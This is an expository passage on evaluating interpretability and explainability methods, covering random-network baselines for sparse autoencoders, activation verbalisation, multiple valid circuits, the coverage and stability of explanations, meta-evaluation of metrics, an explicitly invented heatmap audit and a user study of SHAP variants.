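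On the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a baseline scored 0.87 for the accuracy of feature descriptions, and a fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90. At detecting a concept from a single feature, the baseline scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoder 0.72. A third test measured causal editing, in which changing some features should make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, without changing its output for the language spoken there. The baseline scored 0.73 and the trained autoencoder 0.72.

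The agreement is weaker when parts of the autoencoder are fully random. Random directions gave editing scores of 0.57 to 0.62, and a random encoder gave 0.63. The share of the activations' variance that the autoencoder reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and 0.60, compared with 0.79 for the baseline whose directions could move. That baseline also leaves room for learning, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length, and the encoder is free to learn anything. The results therefore show that an autoencoder can score well with directions that stay close to random, but they don't show that it can do so without learning.

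Another weakness of the single-feature test is that the researcher chooses the best feature for each concept from a very large set. The Gemma autoencoders had 73,728 features, so some will match a concept by chance. At one setting, one baseline with fully random directions scored 0.70 on this test, the same as the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

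### Descriptions without access to the model

Some explanations can be tested more strictly by removing access to the target model altogether. Verbalisation methods insert a target model's activations into a second language model, which answers questions about them. These methods are attractive because a developer could ask what a model knows. But the second model has knowledge of its own, and the activations may contain little more than the text that the target model just read.

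Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on a benchmark from earlier work. A typical item has "United States" as the subject and asks for the currency. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into the second model without further training, while LIT trains the second model to answer questions about the activations of all the tokens. For comparison, an ordinary copy of the model received the text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average share of correct answers over six kinds of fact:

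| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Patchscopes scored poorly even though it was run once for each layer of the second model and counted as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. LIT was significantly better than the text-only model at naming an athlete's position (0.66 against 0.59). With Llama, it was also significantly better at naming the athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76), but with Ministral it was significantly worse on the same sport questions.

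LIT may have used information the target model had computed, even though it only tied with the text-only model on Llama. The text-only model was a copy of the target, so it contained the same factual knowledge and could produce the same answers without that information. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether LIT used it.

To check whether the text alone could account for LIT's answers, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary copy of Llama, given the reconstruction, again averaged 0.64. The activations therefore contained enough of the text for that copy to answer from its own knowledge.

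In further experiments, the researchers gave the two models different knowledge. The descriptions often reflected what the second model knew, and when it knew something the target didn't, it made up answers from that knowledge. These methods have been proposed for finding harmful knowledge inside a model, but a developer could read a fluent account of a dangerous procedure and attribute it to the target when it came from the second model.

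### A low bar, and the case for better methods

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the comparison with random networks a low bar. Passing it shows that training affected the score, but an unfaithful explanation can also pass. For example, one method in the feature-removal tests selected words typical of whichever label the model predicted. A random network predicts labels more or less arbitrarily, so the selected words would often point to the wrong label. The trained network would easily score higher, even though the method uses nothing about the model except its predictions.

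Others hold that these failures are specific to particular methods and that better methods will fix them. An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, in which the choice of method clearly mattered, gives this view some support. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder to recover them. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three, although it and the other two types explained about two thirds of the variance.

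In a more realistic version, some directions were much rarer than others. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others between 7% and 9%. The researchers could identify the best method only because they knew the true directions, not from the usual score, so developing better methods depends on having better tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many proposed fixes, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are statistical controls that researchers introduced one method at a time.

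### Many perfect circuits

A stricter kind of explanation consists of a circuit, which is a part of the network that produces the behaviour on its own, and a description of what each neuron in it computes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an explanation is unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every possible circuit.

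They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed 535.8 consistent ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they replaced its activation with the value from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

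In another of their XOR networks, one neuron can be read as either of two logic gates. It was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when one input was 1, and least active when both were 1. The neuron computes NOR ("neither input is 1") if a researcher sets the cut-off between the highest and middle activity levels, and NAND ("not both inputs are 1") if the cut-off is between the middle and lowest levels. Both readings fit the rest of the circuit if the other neurons are read suitably.

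Some of these conflicts seem to come from requiring every neuron to be a logic gate. A neuron with three levels could be counting the inputs that are 1, and that description covers both readings. Other conflicts are mostly about naming. In the same network, two of the matching algorithms use the same neurons in the same way and differ only in which state counts as 1. The total of more than 45,000 therefore overstates the number of distinct explanations. But the 85 circuits are different parts of the network, and relabelling does not merge them.

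When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this experiment had exactly one. Training a network to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, so it is not known how far the result applies to such models.

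### Why passing the test does not make an explanation unique

All 85 circuits have a perfect score, and random networks rarely compute XOR, so each circuit would pass the null test with the same low p-value. The test therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. The problem there was not a false discovery, since those networks did compute the gate.

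*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves the point with a much smaller network. The input X is 0 or 1, two neurons A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

A candidate circuit keeps some of the neurons and sets the others to 0. On ordinary inputs, A alone gives the right output every time, and so do B alone and the two together. Those three come apart only when a researcher intervenes on a neuron, for example by forcing it to 1 while the input is 0:

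| Circuit | Ordinary inputs | Predicted output with A forced to 1 | Predicted output with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Always right | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | Always right | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Always right | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | Wrong when X is 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The network itself | | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both neurons matches the network in every column. Running more ordinary inputs would never reveal this, because the three successful circuits agree on all of them. Preferring the simplest explanation would rule out the correct circuit and leave a tie between A alone and B alone.

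The remedy is to run more tests on the network, as forcing values does here. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that match every result perfectly. In a large network, however, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and the 159 matches for XOR had already passed one demanding kind of intervention test.

Having several explanations remain is a problem for some purposes but not others. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict the small network's output can use A alone, B alone or both. But an engineer who wants to stop the network from producing a 1 needs to account for both neurons. If they trust the circuit with A alone and disable A, the output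 won't change, because B still copies the input.

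## Checks for coverage, robustness and agreement with ground truth

The circuit with A alone scored perfectly only on ordinary inputs. Coverage, the share of relevant cases to which an explanation or a test of it applies, makes such limits explicit.

### Precision and coverage of rules

Coverage is easiest to measure when the explanation is a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining a prediction by a rule that is nearly always sufficient for it. If a model labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, the rule might be that a text containing both "not" and "bad" gets that label. To test a rule A, their method makes altered copies z of the input x by replacing other words with similar ones, and estimates two quantities:

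$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ holds for } z\big) \qquad\quad \text{coverage}(A) = P\big(A \text{ holds for } z\big)$$

Coverage is the share of copies that fit the rule, and precision is the share of those that keep the original prediction. The method searches for the rule with the widest coverage among those with a precision of at least 95%. Precision alone would be a poor target because a rule that lists every feature of the input is always precise but applies to almost no other input.

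On three datasets and three types of model, the average rule was right for 93.4% to 99.7% of the test cases it applied to, but it applied to only 1.1% to 28.6% of all test cases. Both of the lowest figures came from a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested. For another model on the same data, an average rule applied to 4.8% of the cases, while ten rules chosen to complement each other together applied to about half.

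Coverage tends to be lowest for borderline predictions. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the rule explaining that prediction needed nine conditions, including his age, race and occupation. The rule is of little use for other people, but it correctly shows that almost any change would reverse the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict a model's answers and to say "I don't know" when unsure. On the income data, students who had seen one rule answered 43% of the cases and got all of them right. Students who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% and were right in 68% of those. The LIME group predicted more of all the cases correctly (61% against 43%), but was confidently wrong about another 28%. Which result is better depends on how harmful a confident mistake is.

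Users should measure coverage themselves, because software may not optimise it directly. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that the default code for text looks for the shortest rule, on the grounds that shorter rules tend to cover more.

### Cases that a test leaves out

A test has coverage too. If researchers score only a share c of the cases, with an average score s between 0 and 1, the average S over all cases must satisfy

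$$c\,s \;\le\; S \;\le\; c\,s + (1 - c)$$

If 60% of the cases are scored and their average is 0.85, the average for all cases could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.91. Readers can calculate these limits from the published figures, but they need scores for the missing cases to calculate the selection gap.

A report should list results for wrong answers and rare cases separately, with the number of cases in each group. If a method makes no errors on 20 scans of a rare disease, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 scans without an error.

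The accuracy of descriptions of features inside a language model needs a similar breakdown by activation strength. Suppose 10% of a feature's activations are strong, and the description fits 95% of the strong activations and 55% of the weak ones. A researcher who samples the two groups equally gets 75%. The correct figure for all activations is 59%, because most are weak.

Complete coverage does not make an explanation right. The method that always highlights the lesion covers every scan.

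### Stability under small changes

Robustness tests make a change that should not matter and check whether the explanation stays the same. The two standard measures are maximum sensitivity and the local Lipschitz estimate:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \|\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x)\| \qquad\qquad \max_{0 < \|\delta\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(x + \delta) - \Phi(x)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation Φ(x) when the input x changes by a small amount δ, where δ is no larger than r. The Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Lower values are better for both. In practice, software tries a limited number of random changes, so it can miss the worst one.

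Lee and colleagues include a function in their benchmark that shows what these measures detect. It is ReLU(x − 100), which stays at zero until x reaches 100 and then rises with x. The table compares two nearby inputs:

| | x = 99.99 | x = 100.01 | Change | Change per unit of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

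The gradient is unstable here, but it correctly describes the function, which starts to respond at 100. A user who wants to know how much x contributed to the output will prefer Integrated Gradients, while one who wants to know what a further increase in x would do needs the gradient. Instability is therefore a reason to examine an explanation more closely, but the explanation may still be faithful.

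Passing is even weaker evidence, because a constant map passes every stability test without using the model. If Φ(x) is the same map for every input, both measures are zero, the best possible score. The map also stays the same when a researcher retrains the network from a different random seed, changes the baseline or stores the image in a different format.

Pairing a stability test with one that requires the explanation to change exposes the constant map, which gives every input the same explanation. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) measured stability and contrastivity for eight variants of SHAP that fill in missing features differently. Contrastivity is higher when explanations differ more between inputs on opposite sides of a decision. The most stable variant had the worst average rank for contrastivity, and the variant with the best contrastivity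 was the least stable. A constant map would score zero on contrastivity, but random noise might score well on it, so neither measure is enough alone.

### Seeds, baselines and input encodings

Stability across seeds shows that a result was not an accident of one training run, but a bias can be just as repeatable. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT ten times to detect statements of cause and effect in groups of three sentences. They presented each group in all six possible orders, so an unbiased method would pick each position equally often. The attributions differed little between runs, with distances of 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 across the two models they tested. Over the ten runs combined, BERT's attributions still leaned slightly towards the last sentence. This lean might come from the model itself, in which case attributions that reflect it would be faithful.

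Changing the baseline often legitimately changes an attribution, because it changes the question. A check for input encodings can reveal an accidental change of baseline. Suppose a model's output is 0.1 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20°C, with a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives the temperature an attribution of 2.0. An engineer then converts the data to Fahrenheit and adjusts the model to keep every output the same. The reading is now 68, and with a baseline of 0 its attribution is 3.8, because 0°F is about −18°C.

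The inverted colours in the watermark study caused the same kind of change. Converting the baseline along with the data (to 32°F here) brings the attribution back to 2.0. If an attribution still differs after that conversion, the method depends on how the file stores the data, which is a fault.

### Agreement between methods

When no reference answer exists, researchers often check whether several methods agree. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

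$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where n is the number of features and dᵢ is the difference between the ranks that two methods give feature i (the formula assumes no ties).

Agreement between two explanation methods counts as separate evidence only if they would not make the same mistakes. For example, two methods that both rank pixels by brightness have a correlation of 1 with each other, whatever the network does. If the network relies most on dark pixels, both can have a correlation of −1 with the correct ranking.

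Some agreement between explanation methods follows from algebra. For a linear model with weights w, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) if they use the same baseline x′, so comparing them tests nothing. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports identical results for SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method in the linear part of an experiment on 116 features from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers then strengthened each feature inside the language model and measured the effect. The shared scores correlated moderately with the importance of the features (0.256) but not with the direction of their effects (−0.054). The linear classifier's own weights correlated much more strongly with direction (0.410).

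A majority vote has the same weakness. On Kamp and colleagues' artificial texts, where labels were random, the method whose preferred positions differed most from the others' was also the most biased in all six combinations of model and dataset. That makes an outlier worth investigating. But with ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, LIME differed from the others more than any method except the plain gradient, even though it was the least biased of the six (0.07). Discarding both outliers would have removed the least biased method as well as the most biased.

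### Testing the metrics

Faithfulness metrics also disagree with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a finding by Tomsett and colleagues that popular metrics correlate weakly, and that one metric often ranks lowest the method that another ranks highest. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) gives one possible cause, that a removal test can destroy more information for some methods than for others. If a test hides each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, it hides about half the text for a method whose scores average 0.5, but only about a tenth for a method whose scores average 0.1. The paper proposes adjusting for this expected loss.

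Disagreement also gives researchers room to choose a convenient result, and *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) found faithfulness evaluations highly susceptible to deliberate manipulation.

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, which tests the metrics used to evaluate explanations. It adds noise to an image or to the network's weights. If the noise is too weak to change the prediction, a metric's scores should stay about the same and rank explanation methods in the same order. If the noise is strong enough to change the prediction, the scores should differ and usually get worse. MetaQuantus rates how well a metric meets each of these four requirements from 0 to 1 and averages the ratings.

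The table shows the averages for seven of the ten metrics on ImageNet photographs. The last two rows are calculated reference points. A metric that always returned the same number would fully meet the two requirements for weak noise and fail the two for strong noise. A metric that returned random numbers would score about half on three requirements and a third on the ranking, because there were three explanation methods to rank.

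| Metric | Property it is meant to measure | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping, a form of deletion test | Faithfulness | 0.70 |
| Randomising the network's weights | Dependence on the model | 0.70 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Robustness | 0.62 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Robustness | 0.61 |
| Share of attribution inside the object | Localisation | 0.58 |
| Pointing game | Localisation | 0.54 |
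| Faithfulness correlation | Faithfulness | 0.48 |
| Always the same number | None | 0.50 |
| Random numbers | None | 0.46 |

Faithfulness correlation compares the total attribution of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. Under weak noise, an explanation method's rank on this metric stayed the same about 34% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from random numbers. The rankings are for single images, so an average over thousands of images could still be informative. But a score for one patient's heatmap would be nearly meaningless at this level of noise.

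The pointing game gave worse scores after strong noise in only 19.6% of comparisons in one test and 2.6% in the other. Hedström and colleagues attribute this to large objects, which even a map scrambled by noise can hit. Hit-or-miss scoring probably adds to the problem, because a map that missed before the noise cannot score worse afterwards, and a map that hits both times produces a tie, which counts as a failure.

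Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric may not be valid, because it can be consistent without measuring what it is supposed to. Checking validity requires a reference to compare the metric with. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared a metric for written reasoning with people's judgements of whether the reasoning was faithful. Given one faithful and one unfaithful text, the metric scored the faithful one higher only 34.9% of the time, significantly worse than guessing. The figure was 47.0%, close to chance, when the model's answer was wrong, and 33.3% when it was right.

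The paper suggests a plausible reason. The metric removes steps from the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. A model that has solved the problem can often work out the missing steps again, so its answer stays the same and the metric counts its reasoning as unfaithful. The human labels are an imperfect reference, because annotators cannot see what the model computed. Still, the paper cites two other studies in which metrics of this kind performed poorly, one of which used references built into the test.

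### Auditing one claim

In this invented example, a company advertises that "the heatmap finds the lesion in 85% of cases". A hospital has 1,000 scans with a known lesion. The company asked experts to outline the lesion in the 600 scans that its model had diagnosed correctly, and the brightest point of the heatmap fell inside the outline in 510 of those (85%).

| Check | Result | Conclusion at this stage |
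|---|---|---|
| The company's 600 scans | 510 hits (85%) | The map usually finds the lesion when the diagnosis is right |
| All 1,000 scans | 660 hits (66%) | The map misses a third of the lesions |
| Location template | 580 hits (58%) | A fixed point does nearly as well |
| 100 random networks | 400 hits on average, 470 at most | Training makes a difference to the map |
| Removal of the lesion | The map is right about the lesion's role in 630 scans (63%) | The map is a weak guide to what the model used |

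The second row also includes the 400 scans that the model got wrong, and the map hit the lesion in only 150 of those. A doctor reading an unconfirmed diagnosis should use the 66% figure.

For the third row, the auditor uses a separate group of patients to find the best fixed point. In the 700 scans with a lesion in a typical place, the heatmap and the fixed point both score 560 hits. In the other 300, the heatmap scores 100 and the fixed point 20. The heatmap follows the image to some extent, but it misses two thirds of the lesions in unusual places.

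None of the random networks reaches 660 hits, so the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the trained network may have learned only the layout of the chest. The fixed point also gets more hits than every random network, so it is the stricter baseline here.

The last check uses two edited copies of each scan. In one, an editor replaces the lesion with healthy-looking tissue. In the other, the editor makes the same kind of change to an equal area of healthy tissue. The auditor counts the model's output as dependent on the lesion if the first edit lowers the predicted probability of disease by at least 10 percentage points more than the second.

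| | Map highlights the lesion | Map highlights something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output depends on the lesion | 420 | 130 | 550 |
| Output does not depend on it | 240 | 210 | 450 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The map correctly indicates whether the model used the lesion in 420 + 210 = 630 scans. A map that always highlighted the lesion would be correct in 550. When the heatmap highlights the lesion, the chance that the model used it is 64%, compared with 55% across all scans. The 210 scans in which the map correctly points elsewhere are only partial successes, because the auditor has not tested whether the model used the highlighted region.

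The company's number was accurate for its 600 scans. The company could defensibly claim that the map's brightest point fell on the lesion in 66% of scans with a lesion, against 58% for a fixed point, and that the model used the lesion in 64% of those hits. This claim would still leave out false alarms, where there is no lesion to outline or remove. For those, the auditor could cover the highlighted region and compare the effect with covering an equal area elsewhere.

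### What the checks cost

The estimates below assume that an expert takes two minutes to outline a lesion and one minute to approve an edited scan, and that a computer takes a tenth of a second to produce a heatmap. These times are also invented, but their relative sizes are instructive.

| Check | Extra work | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring all cases | 400 outlines, about 13 hours of expert time | A map that matches the outlines without using the model |
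| Location template | Outlines for 200 other patients, about 7 hours | Reliance on something other than the lesion |
| 100 random networks | 100,000 heatmaps, about 3 hours of computing | An unfaithful map that training affects |
| Stability, 50 small changes per scan | 50,000 heatmaps, about 1.4 hours of computing | A constant map |
| Stability across five seeds | Five new training runs | A bias that repeats in every run |
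| Agreement with a second method | 1,000 heatmaps, under 2 minutes of computing | A bias that both methods share |
| Removal of the lesion | 2,000 edited scans, about 33 hours of expert time | Effects that the edit itself causes or conceals |

Checking agreement takes the least effort but is among the least informative checks. The removal check takes the most expert time and comes closest to testing the claim that matters, so it may make sense to run it on a random sample. A sample of 100 scans would take about three hours of expert time, and a result of 63% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 72%.

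### When no counterfactual answer exists

A counterfactual answer is the one the model would have given, or should have given, if part of the input had been different. Researchers can find out whether a model used a lesion by editing the lesion and comparing the model's outputs before and after. They need to know the correct answer after an edit only if the test scores the new answer as right or wrong, as the arithmetic test did.

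The problem is harder when nobody can make a realistic edit. An editor can paint over a small nodule, but not easily over a disease that has spread through both lungs. If editing works for 700 of the 1,000 scans and the map is right for 441 of those, the coverage formula gives limits of 44% and 74% for the share of all scans where the map is right. Reporting only the 63% from the editable scans would assume that the map is right equally often for the other 300, even though they probably contain the more extensive disease.

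Pairs of real scans, such as one patient's scans before and after treatment, can sometimes stand in for an edit. This is weaker evidence because the patient may have changed in other ways and the scans may come from different machines. Researchers can also test the method on a hand-built network, but the result may not hold for the model being explained. If none of these options is available, they should limit their claim to plausibility, for example "The map matches the experts' outlines in 66% of scans", which needs no counterfactual.

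### Do better scores lead to better decisions?

Even if a metric tests faithfulness, it may not predict any benefit to users. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues studied this question with 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews across five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud detection.

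Participants saw a model's risk score and a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, calculated with one of the eight SHAP variants. A control condition had no explanation. Participants judged whether the case was risky, rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear. The researchers trained a fast approximation for each variant in the same way, so that differences in software would not affect the comparison.

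They reported human outcomes as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The baseline for accuracy and confidence is the control condition, and for clarity it is the average explanation. Four of the variants show the pattern:

| How the variant fills in missing features | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
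| With zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| From cases with selected model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Each from the data, independently | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| From the data, to fit the visible features | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |

The variants with the best deletion and insertion scores were among those that participants found most confusing, and the clearest variant tied for the worst insertion score. When the researchers predicted clarity and confidence case by case, none of the standard metrics showed the expected positive relationship. Explanations that concentrated credit on fewer features were associated with lower confidence. The display may partly explain this, because participants always saw four bars, regardless of how many features had received credit.

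Across all eight variants, the odds ratios for accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none differed reliably from 1. Several variants significantly increased confidence, with odds ratios of up to 1.58. For example, if people made 40% of decisions with strong confidence without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to about 51%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily. Higher confidence alone does not prove automation bias, because people would also have to follow the model more often when it is wrong.

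The accuracy results are less precise than one would expect from 3,735 reviews, because the reviews were split among nine conditions. For the variant with the highest accuracy, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7 for the odds ratio. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, this variant could have lowered their accuracy to 76% or raised it to 87%.

The researchers tested whether the metrics predicted clarity and confidence, but not whether they predicted accuracy. Ranking the eight variants by their published averages gives a rough estimate of the correlation with accuracy, which is 0.02 for the insertion score and −0.07 for the deletion score. With only eight variants, a true correlation as high as 0.7 could produce such results, so the study provides no evidence that a better benchmark score leads to better decisions, but doesn't rule it out.
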